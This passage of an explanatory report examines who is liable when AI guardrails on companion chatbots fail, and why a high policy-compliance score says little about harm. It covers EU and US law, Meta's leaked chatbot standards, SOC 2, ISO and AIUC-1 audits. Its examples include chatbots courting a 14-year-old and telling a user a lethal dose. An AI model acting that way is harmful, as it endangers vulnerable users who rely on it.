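| The operator ticked a category whose definition it couldn't inspect | Very weak |

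The vendor has to prove the defence. If both companies contributed to the gap, the wording doesn't settle whether a partial cause is enough.

American law denies a similar defence to contractors who follow obviously dangerous plans, but Article 11 has no such exception. A vendor that noticed the missing rule and said nothing could therefore be better off under the directive than under American negligence law. The directive still allows negligence claims under national law, however, and the vendor's silence would be good evidence in such a claim.

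### Provider and deployer

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 25*). A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes (springlex, *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*). An operator that builds a companion on another company's model and sells it under its own brand is therefore the companion's provider. It is also the deployer of the guardrail, and the vendor is the guardrail's provider. The law firm Shoosmiths notes that one company can have both roles.

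The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for selecting job applicants. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

An operator could turn a guardrail into a high-risk system just by writing a policy. If an employer buys a policy-reading classifier meant for checking chatbot messages and gives it a policy for rejecting job applications, the employer has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The vendor would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the employer access for testing. The vendor can avoid these duties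 by clearly specifying in advance that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, and most vendors will presumably do so in their terms.

Article 25 also covers suppliers whose products go into somebody else's high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A vendor whose guardrail checks a recruitment chatbot would have to sign such an agreement, and terms that only disclaim accuracy wouldn't meet this requirement. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

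The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made breaches of these supplier duties punishable by fines. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for smaller companies.

### Is a guardrail a safety component?

Some AI systems are high-risk because they are "safety components". Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. A self-harm detector seems to meet both tests, while a guardrail that stops a shop's chatbot from mentioning competitors meets neither.

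On this route, a guardrail that meets the definition is high-risk only if it also belongs to a product that certain EU safety laws cover, such as a toy or a medical device, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. An ordinary companion app isn't such a product, but if the same companion were built into a doll, its guardrail could be high-risk. The Act separately lists safety components used in running power grids and other critical services, so a guardrail that works as one could also be high-risk.

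The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026, before the definition changed. The law firm William Fry reports that the Commission resisted pressure to interpret the high-risk category broadly, so it is unlikely to extend the category to chat apps.

### A rule the operator can't leave out

The 2026 amendments do mention guardrails for one kind of harm. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council list "runtime prompt guardrails" and content filters as examples of safeguards, and expect them to match the state of the art.

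The provider of an image generator can't excuse itself by saying its policy never mentioned undressing people, because the law supplies the missing rule, much as a vendor's floor would. But the duty to follow that rule falls on the provider, and the company that sold it the filter has no equivalent duty.

These are the main dates after the amendments:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The AI Act's original bans |
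| August 2, 2026 | Most general rules, including the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI |
| December 2, 2026 | The bans on intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| December 9, 2026 | National laws under the Product Liability Directive |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, including Article 25 |
| August 2, 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products such as toys |

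High-risk systems already on the market when their date arrives are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly.

### The three users in Europe

The woman benefits most from European law. The policy banned the reply, so the vendor can't blame a missing rule, and she doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive also has no immunity for filter vendors like the one Section 230 might give them in the United States. The vendor's best argument is that the operator's design of the app caused the defect, which it could make if the operator sent only the latest message to a guardrail that could read whole conversations. That argument is much weaker if the guardrail could never have used the earlier messages.

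The man whose operator left the guardrail in trial mode has a good claim against the operator, which is liable for a defective app even if it forgot the setting innocently. His claim against the vendor is harder to make, as in America, because the guardrail detected the danger. But the directive counts some misuse as foreseeable, including mistakes that result from "a lack of concentration". Forgetting to switch off trial mode is such a mistake, which would support his argument that the design was unsafe.

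If the secret romance left the 14-year-old boy with a diagnosed, recognised psychological illness, the operator could be liable, since children are foreseeable users of a companion app. If he was only unhappy, he would have no claim under the directive. The American rule on safety services is stricter, because it requires physical harm. The vendor would have a strong defence if the operator wrote the incomplete policy alone, but a much weaker one if the operator used the vendor's template for companion apps.

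| User | Claim against the vendor in the US | Claim against the vendor in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | Reasonable, but she must prove carelessness | Stronger, with no need to prove carelessness |
| The man | Weak | Weak, but slightly better |
| The boy | Weak | Weak, unless the vendor supplied the policy |

The AI Act adds little to these claims. The companion app isn't high-risk unless it does something on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as reading emotions from a user's voice. In the boy's case, the app might break an older ban on AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A regulator could then fine the operator, but the boy wouldn't receive the money.

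### Late laws and open questions

A directive takes effect through national laws, and some of them are late. In Germany, the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from December 9 (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, the government had not sent its bill to parliament as of December 4 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). An Austrian injured by a newly launched app might have to rely on the old law for now, because a directive can't by itself impose obligations on a private company. Judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and someone who suffers a loss because of the delay may be able to sue the state.

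Legal scholars disagree about how to judge whether an AI system is defective. One approach compares it with a careful person doing the same job, and another compares it with similar systems. The choice could decide the woman's case, because a person who had read the conversation would almost certainly have blocked the number, but several competing guardrails might also have missed it.

There is also no agreed way to divide the AI Act's duties among companies that contribute to one product. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) proposes dividing them among model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, based on principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. A guardrail vendor doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups, but by those principles it should be responsible for its classifier's mistakes and perhaps for warning customers about dangers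 it has seen elsewhere.

The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist parties are split over reviving such rules. Until they agree, a bank customer who loses money, or a boy whose distress falls short of an illness, will have to rely on national laws, which differ by country.

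## What is a compliance record worth when the customer wrote the rules?

An operator facing a lawsuit or a regulator will want to produce its records. They might show that its guardrail checked every message for a year and gave the verdict the policy required 99% of the time. Those records are good evidence of fidelity, meaning that the system followed its policy, but they are no evidence of adequacy, which is whether the policy covers the harms the product can cause.

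### A 99% score on half the harm

Suppose the companion app sends a million replies in a month, and 10,000 of them would harm somebody. The operator's policy bans half of these, such as instructions for self-harm, but doesn't cover the rest, such as romantic messages to children. The guardrail correctly classifies 99% of the messages the policy bans and 99% of those it permits.

| Harmful replies | Total | Blocked | Delivered |
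|---|---|---|---|
| Banned by the policy | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 |
| Not mentioned in the policy | 5,000 | 50 | 4,950 |
| All | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Half of the harmful replies, 5,000 in all, reach users. An auditor who compared the guardrail's verdicts with the policy would mark 4,950 of these deliveries as correct, because the policy allowed them. The auditor would also mark the guardrail wrong each time it blocked a harmful reply that the policy didn't mention.

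Buying a better guardrail wouldn't help. One that never made a mistake would block all 5,000 banned replies and deliver all 5,000 of the others, so exactly as many harmful replies would get through as before. If *c* is the share of harmful replies that the policy bans (its coverage), *r* is the share of banned replies that the guardrail catches, and *f* is the share of permitted replies that it wrongly flags, then the share of harmful replies it blocks is

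*cr* + (1 − *c*)*f*

which is 0.495 + 0.005, or 50%, in this example. Now suppose the operator adds rules until the policy covers 80% of the harm, and the new rules are so hard to apply that the guardrail catches only 90% of violations. It then blocks 72.2% of the harmful replies. The compliance record looks worse, but 2,220 fewer harmful replies get through each month.

A company judged only on how accurately it enforces its own rules has a reason to delete the rules that are hardest to enforce. In Zentropi's tests, the current CoPE model averaged an F1 of 0.81 across seven topics. A company that kept only its rules on self-harm and hate speech could report 0.90 with the same software.

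### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

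The policy in the companion app example omitted romance with minors because nobody thought of it, whereas Meta's staff had considered the subject and decided what to allow. The standards allowed a chatbot to comment on a child's attractiveness but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They banned hate speech but made an exception that let the chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The chatbot could also falsely claim that a living member of the British royal family had a disease, provided it added that the claim was untrue.

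Meta wrote these standards for its own products, so no customer or guardrail vendor was involved. But a policy-reading classifier that enforced them perfectly would have allowed the messages in which the companion told a 14-year-old that it loved him.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies prohibit sexualised role play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to release the updated document.

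If Stone was right, Meta had two contradictory sets of rules. A flirtatious reply to a child would have complied with the detailed standards but broken the general policy, so the compliance score would have depended on which document the auditor received. The lawyers, engineers and ethicist who approved the standards either missed the contradiction or accepted it.

US Senator Markey's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots* objected that Meta had used the guidelines internally and revised them only after Reuters made them public. Senator Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft and final version of the standards, the specifications of Meta's guardrails and classifiers, and any known gaps. Those documents would be more useful than a pass rate, because the drafts might show whether anyone objected to the passage before Meta approved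 it.

Meta later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025). In January 2026, Meta announced it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Journalists prompted the first change, and no audit is publicly known to have flagged the passage.

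### What do auditors check?

Computer security auditors have worked with self-chosen rules for years. Large customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's controls (the measures it takes to manage risks). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover subjects such as data access and incident handling. For many of them, the test is whether the supplier does enough "to meet the entity's objectives". AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) explains that in a SOC 2 report those objectives relate to the supplier's own commitments to customers and its requirements for the system. The supplier's management can also customise the detailed points that accompany each criterion.

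METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is a typical example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, chose which criteria applied, identified the risks and stated its controls. The auditor, Insight Assurance, then gave its opinion that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's commitments as of August 1, 2025. A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period.

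Because the auditor judges the design of the controls, a company that promises to encrypt customer data can't satisfy the auditor with a control that leaves half of it unencrypted. But if the companion app's operator never promised to keep its characters from courting children, the auditor has no such promise to check the controls against. The report's scope can also leave out suppliers. METR's report excludes the services of AWS, which hosts its platform, and an operator's report could exclude its guardrail vendor in the same way.

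ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, gives companies more freedom over their controls. The company assesses its own risks, decides which controls it needs and records them in a "statement of applicability". It must also compare its choices with the list in the standard's Annex A and justify any control it leaves out. SecAware's *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)* (2022) quotes a note in the standard that lets organisations design their own controls or take them from any source. The auditor then checks whether the company has implemented its controls as described, according to *The importance of your Statement of Applicability when implementing ISO 27001*, a guide from Australia's employment department (DEWR).

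Hinson (2025), in *Smarten-up your ISO 27001 SoA with custom controls*, shows how far a company can take this freedom. One Annex A control requires management to define, approve, publish and communicate its security policies, get staff to acknowledge them, and review them at planned intervals and after major changes. Hinson suggests that a company could replace this with one sentence of its own, "Our information security policies are made available on the corporate intranet", and prove conformity by showing the auditor the intranet.

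Hinson, a consultant who sells help with such controls, makes a serious argument for the approach. The Annex A wording is vague, and managers may take more care over controls they wrote for their own risks than over a generic checklist. The company must also show that it considered the whole annex, but Hinson thinks a short statement from management could be enough. The example also cuts seven requirements to one and makes a perfect score easier to get.

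ISO 42001 (2023) applies the same method to AI. Its 38 controls cover matters such as assessing an AI system's impact and dealing with suppliers. The company states whether each one applies and why, and auditors can object to an exclusion that has no credible reason, according to SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*. The software company SAP publishes its statement. Auditors first check documents and design, and then how well the system works in practice, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The certificate lasts three years.

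The certificate covers the company's "management system", the procedures by which it governs AI. Under the final draft of the standard (ISO/IEC, 2023), companies can take a risk-based approach, so that the level of control suits each use of AI. Somebody at the companion app could use the required impact assessment to think about lonely teenagers. If nobody does, the company could still have a well-run process and a valid certificate.

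### A certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 comes closest to certifying what a guardrail does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The January 2026 version has 49 controls, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. Companies must have safeguards against a set list of harmful outputs, including high-risk advice, offensive content and deception, and against any further risks they define themselves. Outside testers check both sets of safeguards at least every three months.

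The company writes its own list of risks, but myctrl.tools' *Define AI risk taxonomy* says the company should align the list with outside frameworks, review it every quarter, and update it after incidents or when new threats appear.

The set list would help the woman who asked "how many?", because telling someone a lethal dose surely counts as high-risk advice. The list doesn't include romance with children, so if the operator hadn't added that topic, the testers might never pretend to be a 14-year-old. The quarterly review would give the operator another chance to notice the gap, especially after lawsuits against other companion apps had made the news.

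An assessment usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026). AIUC looks for gaps, helps the company fix them and runs the technical tests. An auditor such as Schellman then decides whether the company conforms. BSI, the British standards body, also audits companies' policies and controls for the scheme, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that a company seeking certification chooses its auditor and which agent to certify. A firm with five chatbots could submit the lowest-risk one. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, whose fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

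AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified unsafe agents. That gives them a good incentive to guard against harms that lead to claims, but it does little for a boy whose parents never find the messages, or whose distress isn't serious enough for a court to compensate.

| Scheme | Who chooses the rules | What the assessor attests |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The company makes the commitments and states the controls, within general criteria set by the AICPA | The controls suit the commitments and, in Type 2, worked over a period |
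| ISO 27001 | The company, after comparing its choices with Annex A | The security management system meets the standard |
| ISO 42001 | The company, after considering 38 controls | The AI management system meets the standard |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC sets a core list of harms and the company adds its own | The agent's safeguards, tests and documents meet the standard |

### What happens when companies stop choosing their auditors

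Companies normally choose and pay their own auditors under all four schemes. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how this arrangement affects the results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories had to hire a private firm to audit them each year and submit the report. The rules included safeguards, such as allowing the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

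The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings.
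- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often by recording a figure just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report this falsely, which cut the rate to about 6%. Some firms audited factories under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from a better set of auditors.

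About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with assigned auditors. The dirtiest factories made the biggest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each of the four changes contributed, and they caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

The experiment shows that auditors can lie for clients who choose and pay them, and that changing the auditors' incentives can largely stop this. It doesn't address weak standards, because the government had set the pollution limits. If each factory had written its own limit, an honest auditor could have measured the smoke accurately and reported that a filthy factory complied.

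A regulator or insurer could adapt the method to guardrails by assigning the tester, paying a flat fee, and having a second team recheck a fifth of the verdicts. That would expose an operator that claimed 99% fidelity and achieved 80%. The companion app would still pass, because its guardrail applied the policy it had.

### When a company overstates its safety

Regulators can act when a company claims more than it can prove. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv Technologies of falsely claiming that the AI-powered scanners it sold to schools would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the FTC's complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing. When the school raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel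 their contracts, but included no fine.

In 2025 the FTC brought a similar case against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The FTC said independent testing had found the detector only 53% accurate on general text, and that its model had been trained only on academic writing. Guardrail vendors face the same risk if they measure accuracy on one kind of policy and advertise it for all kinds.

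A vendor that says "our guardrail follows your policy 99% of the time" may be telling the truth even when half of the harm gets through. An operator that advertised the same figure as "99% safe for teenagers" would be in more trouble, because the FTC judges an advertisement's overall impression as well as its literal wording. The law on deception therefore discourages exaggeration, but it has little effect on an operator that makes no safety promises.

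The FTC can also act against unfair practices, meaning ones that cause substantial harm which consumers can't reasonably avoid and which the benefits don't outweigh. It can demand information without accusing anyone, as it did in September 2025 when it ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. A fidelity score would be a poor answer because it doesn't measure those effects.

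### Should certified companies get legal protection?

Some legislators want to reward companies for meeting a recognised standard. In 2018, Ohio gave companies a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if their computer security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the ISO 27000 family of standards.

A 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have gone further for AI. The state's attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A developer whose product was certified when it caused harm would have had a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Proposals in 2026 have kept private certifiers, now often called "independent verification organisations", and some form of legal protection for the companies they approve.

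Supporters argue that specialists can update standards faster than legislators can amend laws, and that protection gives companies a reason to submit to testing. A small operator might also be more certain of what the law requires. These advantages hold if the certifier sets demanding rules, but certifiers competing for customers could attract them with easy standards, much as Gujarat's auditors sold cheap reports.

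The protection would do the most damage if a company could qualify for it by following a policy it had written itself. In the earlier example, 4,950 of the 5,000 harmful replies that reach users comply with the operator's policy, so a defence based on compliance would cover 99% of them.

A safer law would protect a company only against claims about harms that the certifier had tested for under the certifier's own rules. The companion app could then earn protection against claims about self-harm, but not about romance with a child. Even under this law, the woman who received the lethal dose could lose her compensation because of a certificate she never agreed to. If the certificate only created a presumption that the operator had been careful, she could still try to prove otherwise.

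### Ways to find a missing rule

Publishing the policy is the easiest remedy. Meta removed its passage on children after a reporter asked about it. In *15th August 2025*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) says he understands why Meta kept the document confidential, but he calls such documents some of the best descriptions of how these systems should behave. He wants AI companies to be more open about them.

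Publishing the policy does help people who want to get around the rules, particularly if it lists banned words. An operator could publish only what it bans and for which users, and keep its thresholds and test examples private. Knowing that a chatbot may not flirt with children hardly helps anyone evade the rule. The bigger weakness is that readers notice a bad rule more easily than a missing one. A parent who read the companion app's policy would find bans on explicit sex and self-harm, and might well feel reassured.

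Checking the policy against an outside list of harms deals with that weakness. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), of the AI-governance company Credo AI, have combined a broad list of AI risks with 42 controls for managing them, and OpenAI's templates for teenagers serve the same purpose on a smaller scale. An operator could follow the method of the ISO standards and, for each harm on the list, either write a rule or give a reason for leaving it out. A hospital could explain in one line why its chatbot discusses anatomy. The companion app's operator would have had to explain in writing why it needed no rule on romance with minors, and somebody would probably have noticed the problem then. The operator should have to give a separate reason for each harm it leaves out. Otherwise, it could dismiss the whole list in one sentence, as Hinson suggests for Annex A.

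Independent reviewers can judge whether those reasons are sound. Meta's standards had many reviewers, but all of them worked for Meta. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommends that people outside the development team challenge how a bank classifies an AI system's risks and sets its thresholds. Changes to policies or guardrails should prompt a new assessment. For companies that use AI from suppliers, Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells auditors to check how the company monitors configuration and logs incidents. That check could have caught the guardrail an operator left in trial mode.

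AIUC also says that the institution, not the assessor, should decide how much risk it accepts. This makes sense for a bank that might lose its own money on a mistaken refund, but less sense for a companion app, where most of the risk falls on users who had no part in the decision. A reviewer of such an app should at least be free to publish an objection.

### Reporting coverage as well as accuracy

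Operators could also report an estimate of coverage next to the accuracy figure. Reviewers who hadn't read the policy would mark the harmful conversations in a random sample, and someone else would check how many of those the policy bans. If the reviewers read 2,000 conversations and found 40 harmful ones, of which the policy bans 22, estimated coverage would be 55%, plus or minus about 15 points. That is imprecise, but it is enough to show that a 99% fidelity score doesn't account for many of the harmful conversations.

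The method can easily miss rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a particular danger, a sample of 2,000 has an 82% chance of missing it. Reviewers could look harder where the danger is likely, such as in long conversations with users who say they are at school, and could also pose as such users. Counting harmful conversations also gives a crude insult the same weight as a lethal dose, so the report should list the most serious gaps separately. Because reviewers would be reading intimate conversations, the operator would need to remove names and limit access to the conversations.

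Reviewers will also disagree about what is harmful. Some would mark every romantic conversation between an adult and a machine as harmful, and others would mark none. An operator could choose lenient reviewers, just as the factories chose lenient auditors. Reforms like Gujarat's would help. An outside body would assign the reviewers, so the operator couldn't pick the people who decide what its policy has missed, and other reviewers would recheck a sample of their work.

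### Don't operators know their users best?

Many operators would object that outsiders don't understand their products, and OpenAI has made a similar argument. Moderators of an app for teenagers in Nairobi may recognise local slang for a drug before any standards body does. Outside lists can also include rules that make no sense for a particular operator. SureCloud points out that a control that is critical for a firm using AI to make credit decisions may be irrelevant to a team that uses AI only to search its own documents.

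This is a good argument for letting operators add whatever rules they like, but a weaker one for letting them leave rules out without explanation. An operator that knows its users should find it easy to explain why a listed harm can't happen in its product, or why a ban would do more damage than the harm.

An operator can know its users well and still not act in their interest. Few companies know more than Meta about how teenagers behave online, yet its staff approved the passage. A companion app earns more when users form attachments and keep coming back, so its operator may be reluctant to classify attachment as a harm. A small operator, by contrast, may have good intentions but too few users to have seen the danger yet.

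The outside list will also have gaps, and an operator that treats it as complete could stop looking for local harms. Combining a common list with a company's own additions, as AIUC-1 does, is sensible if the common list includes the worst known harms to the product's users. For companion apps, that would mean adding romance with children to the list. The lawsuits and Meta's leaked standards have made that danger public, so an operator writing a policy today can't reasonably claim it was unforeseeable.
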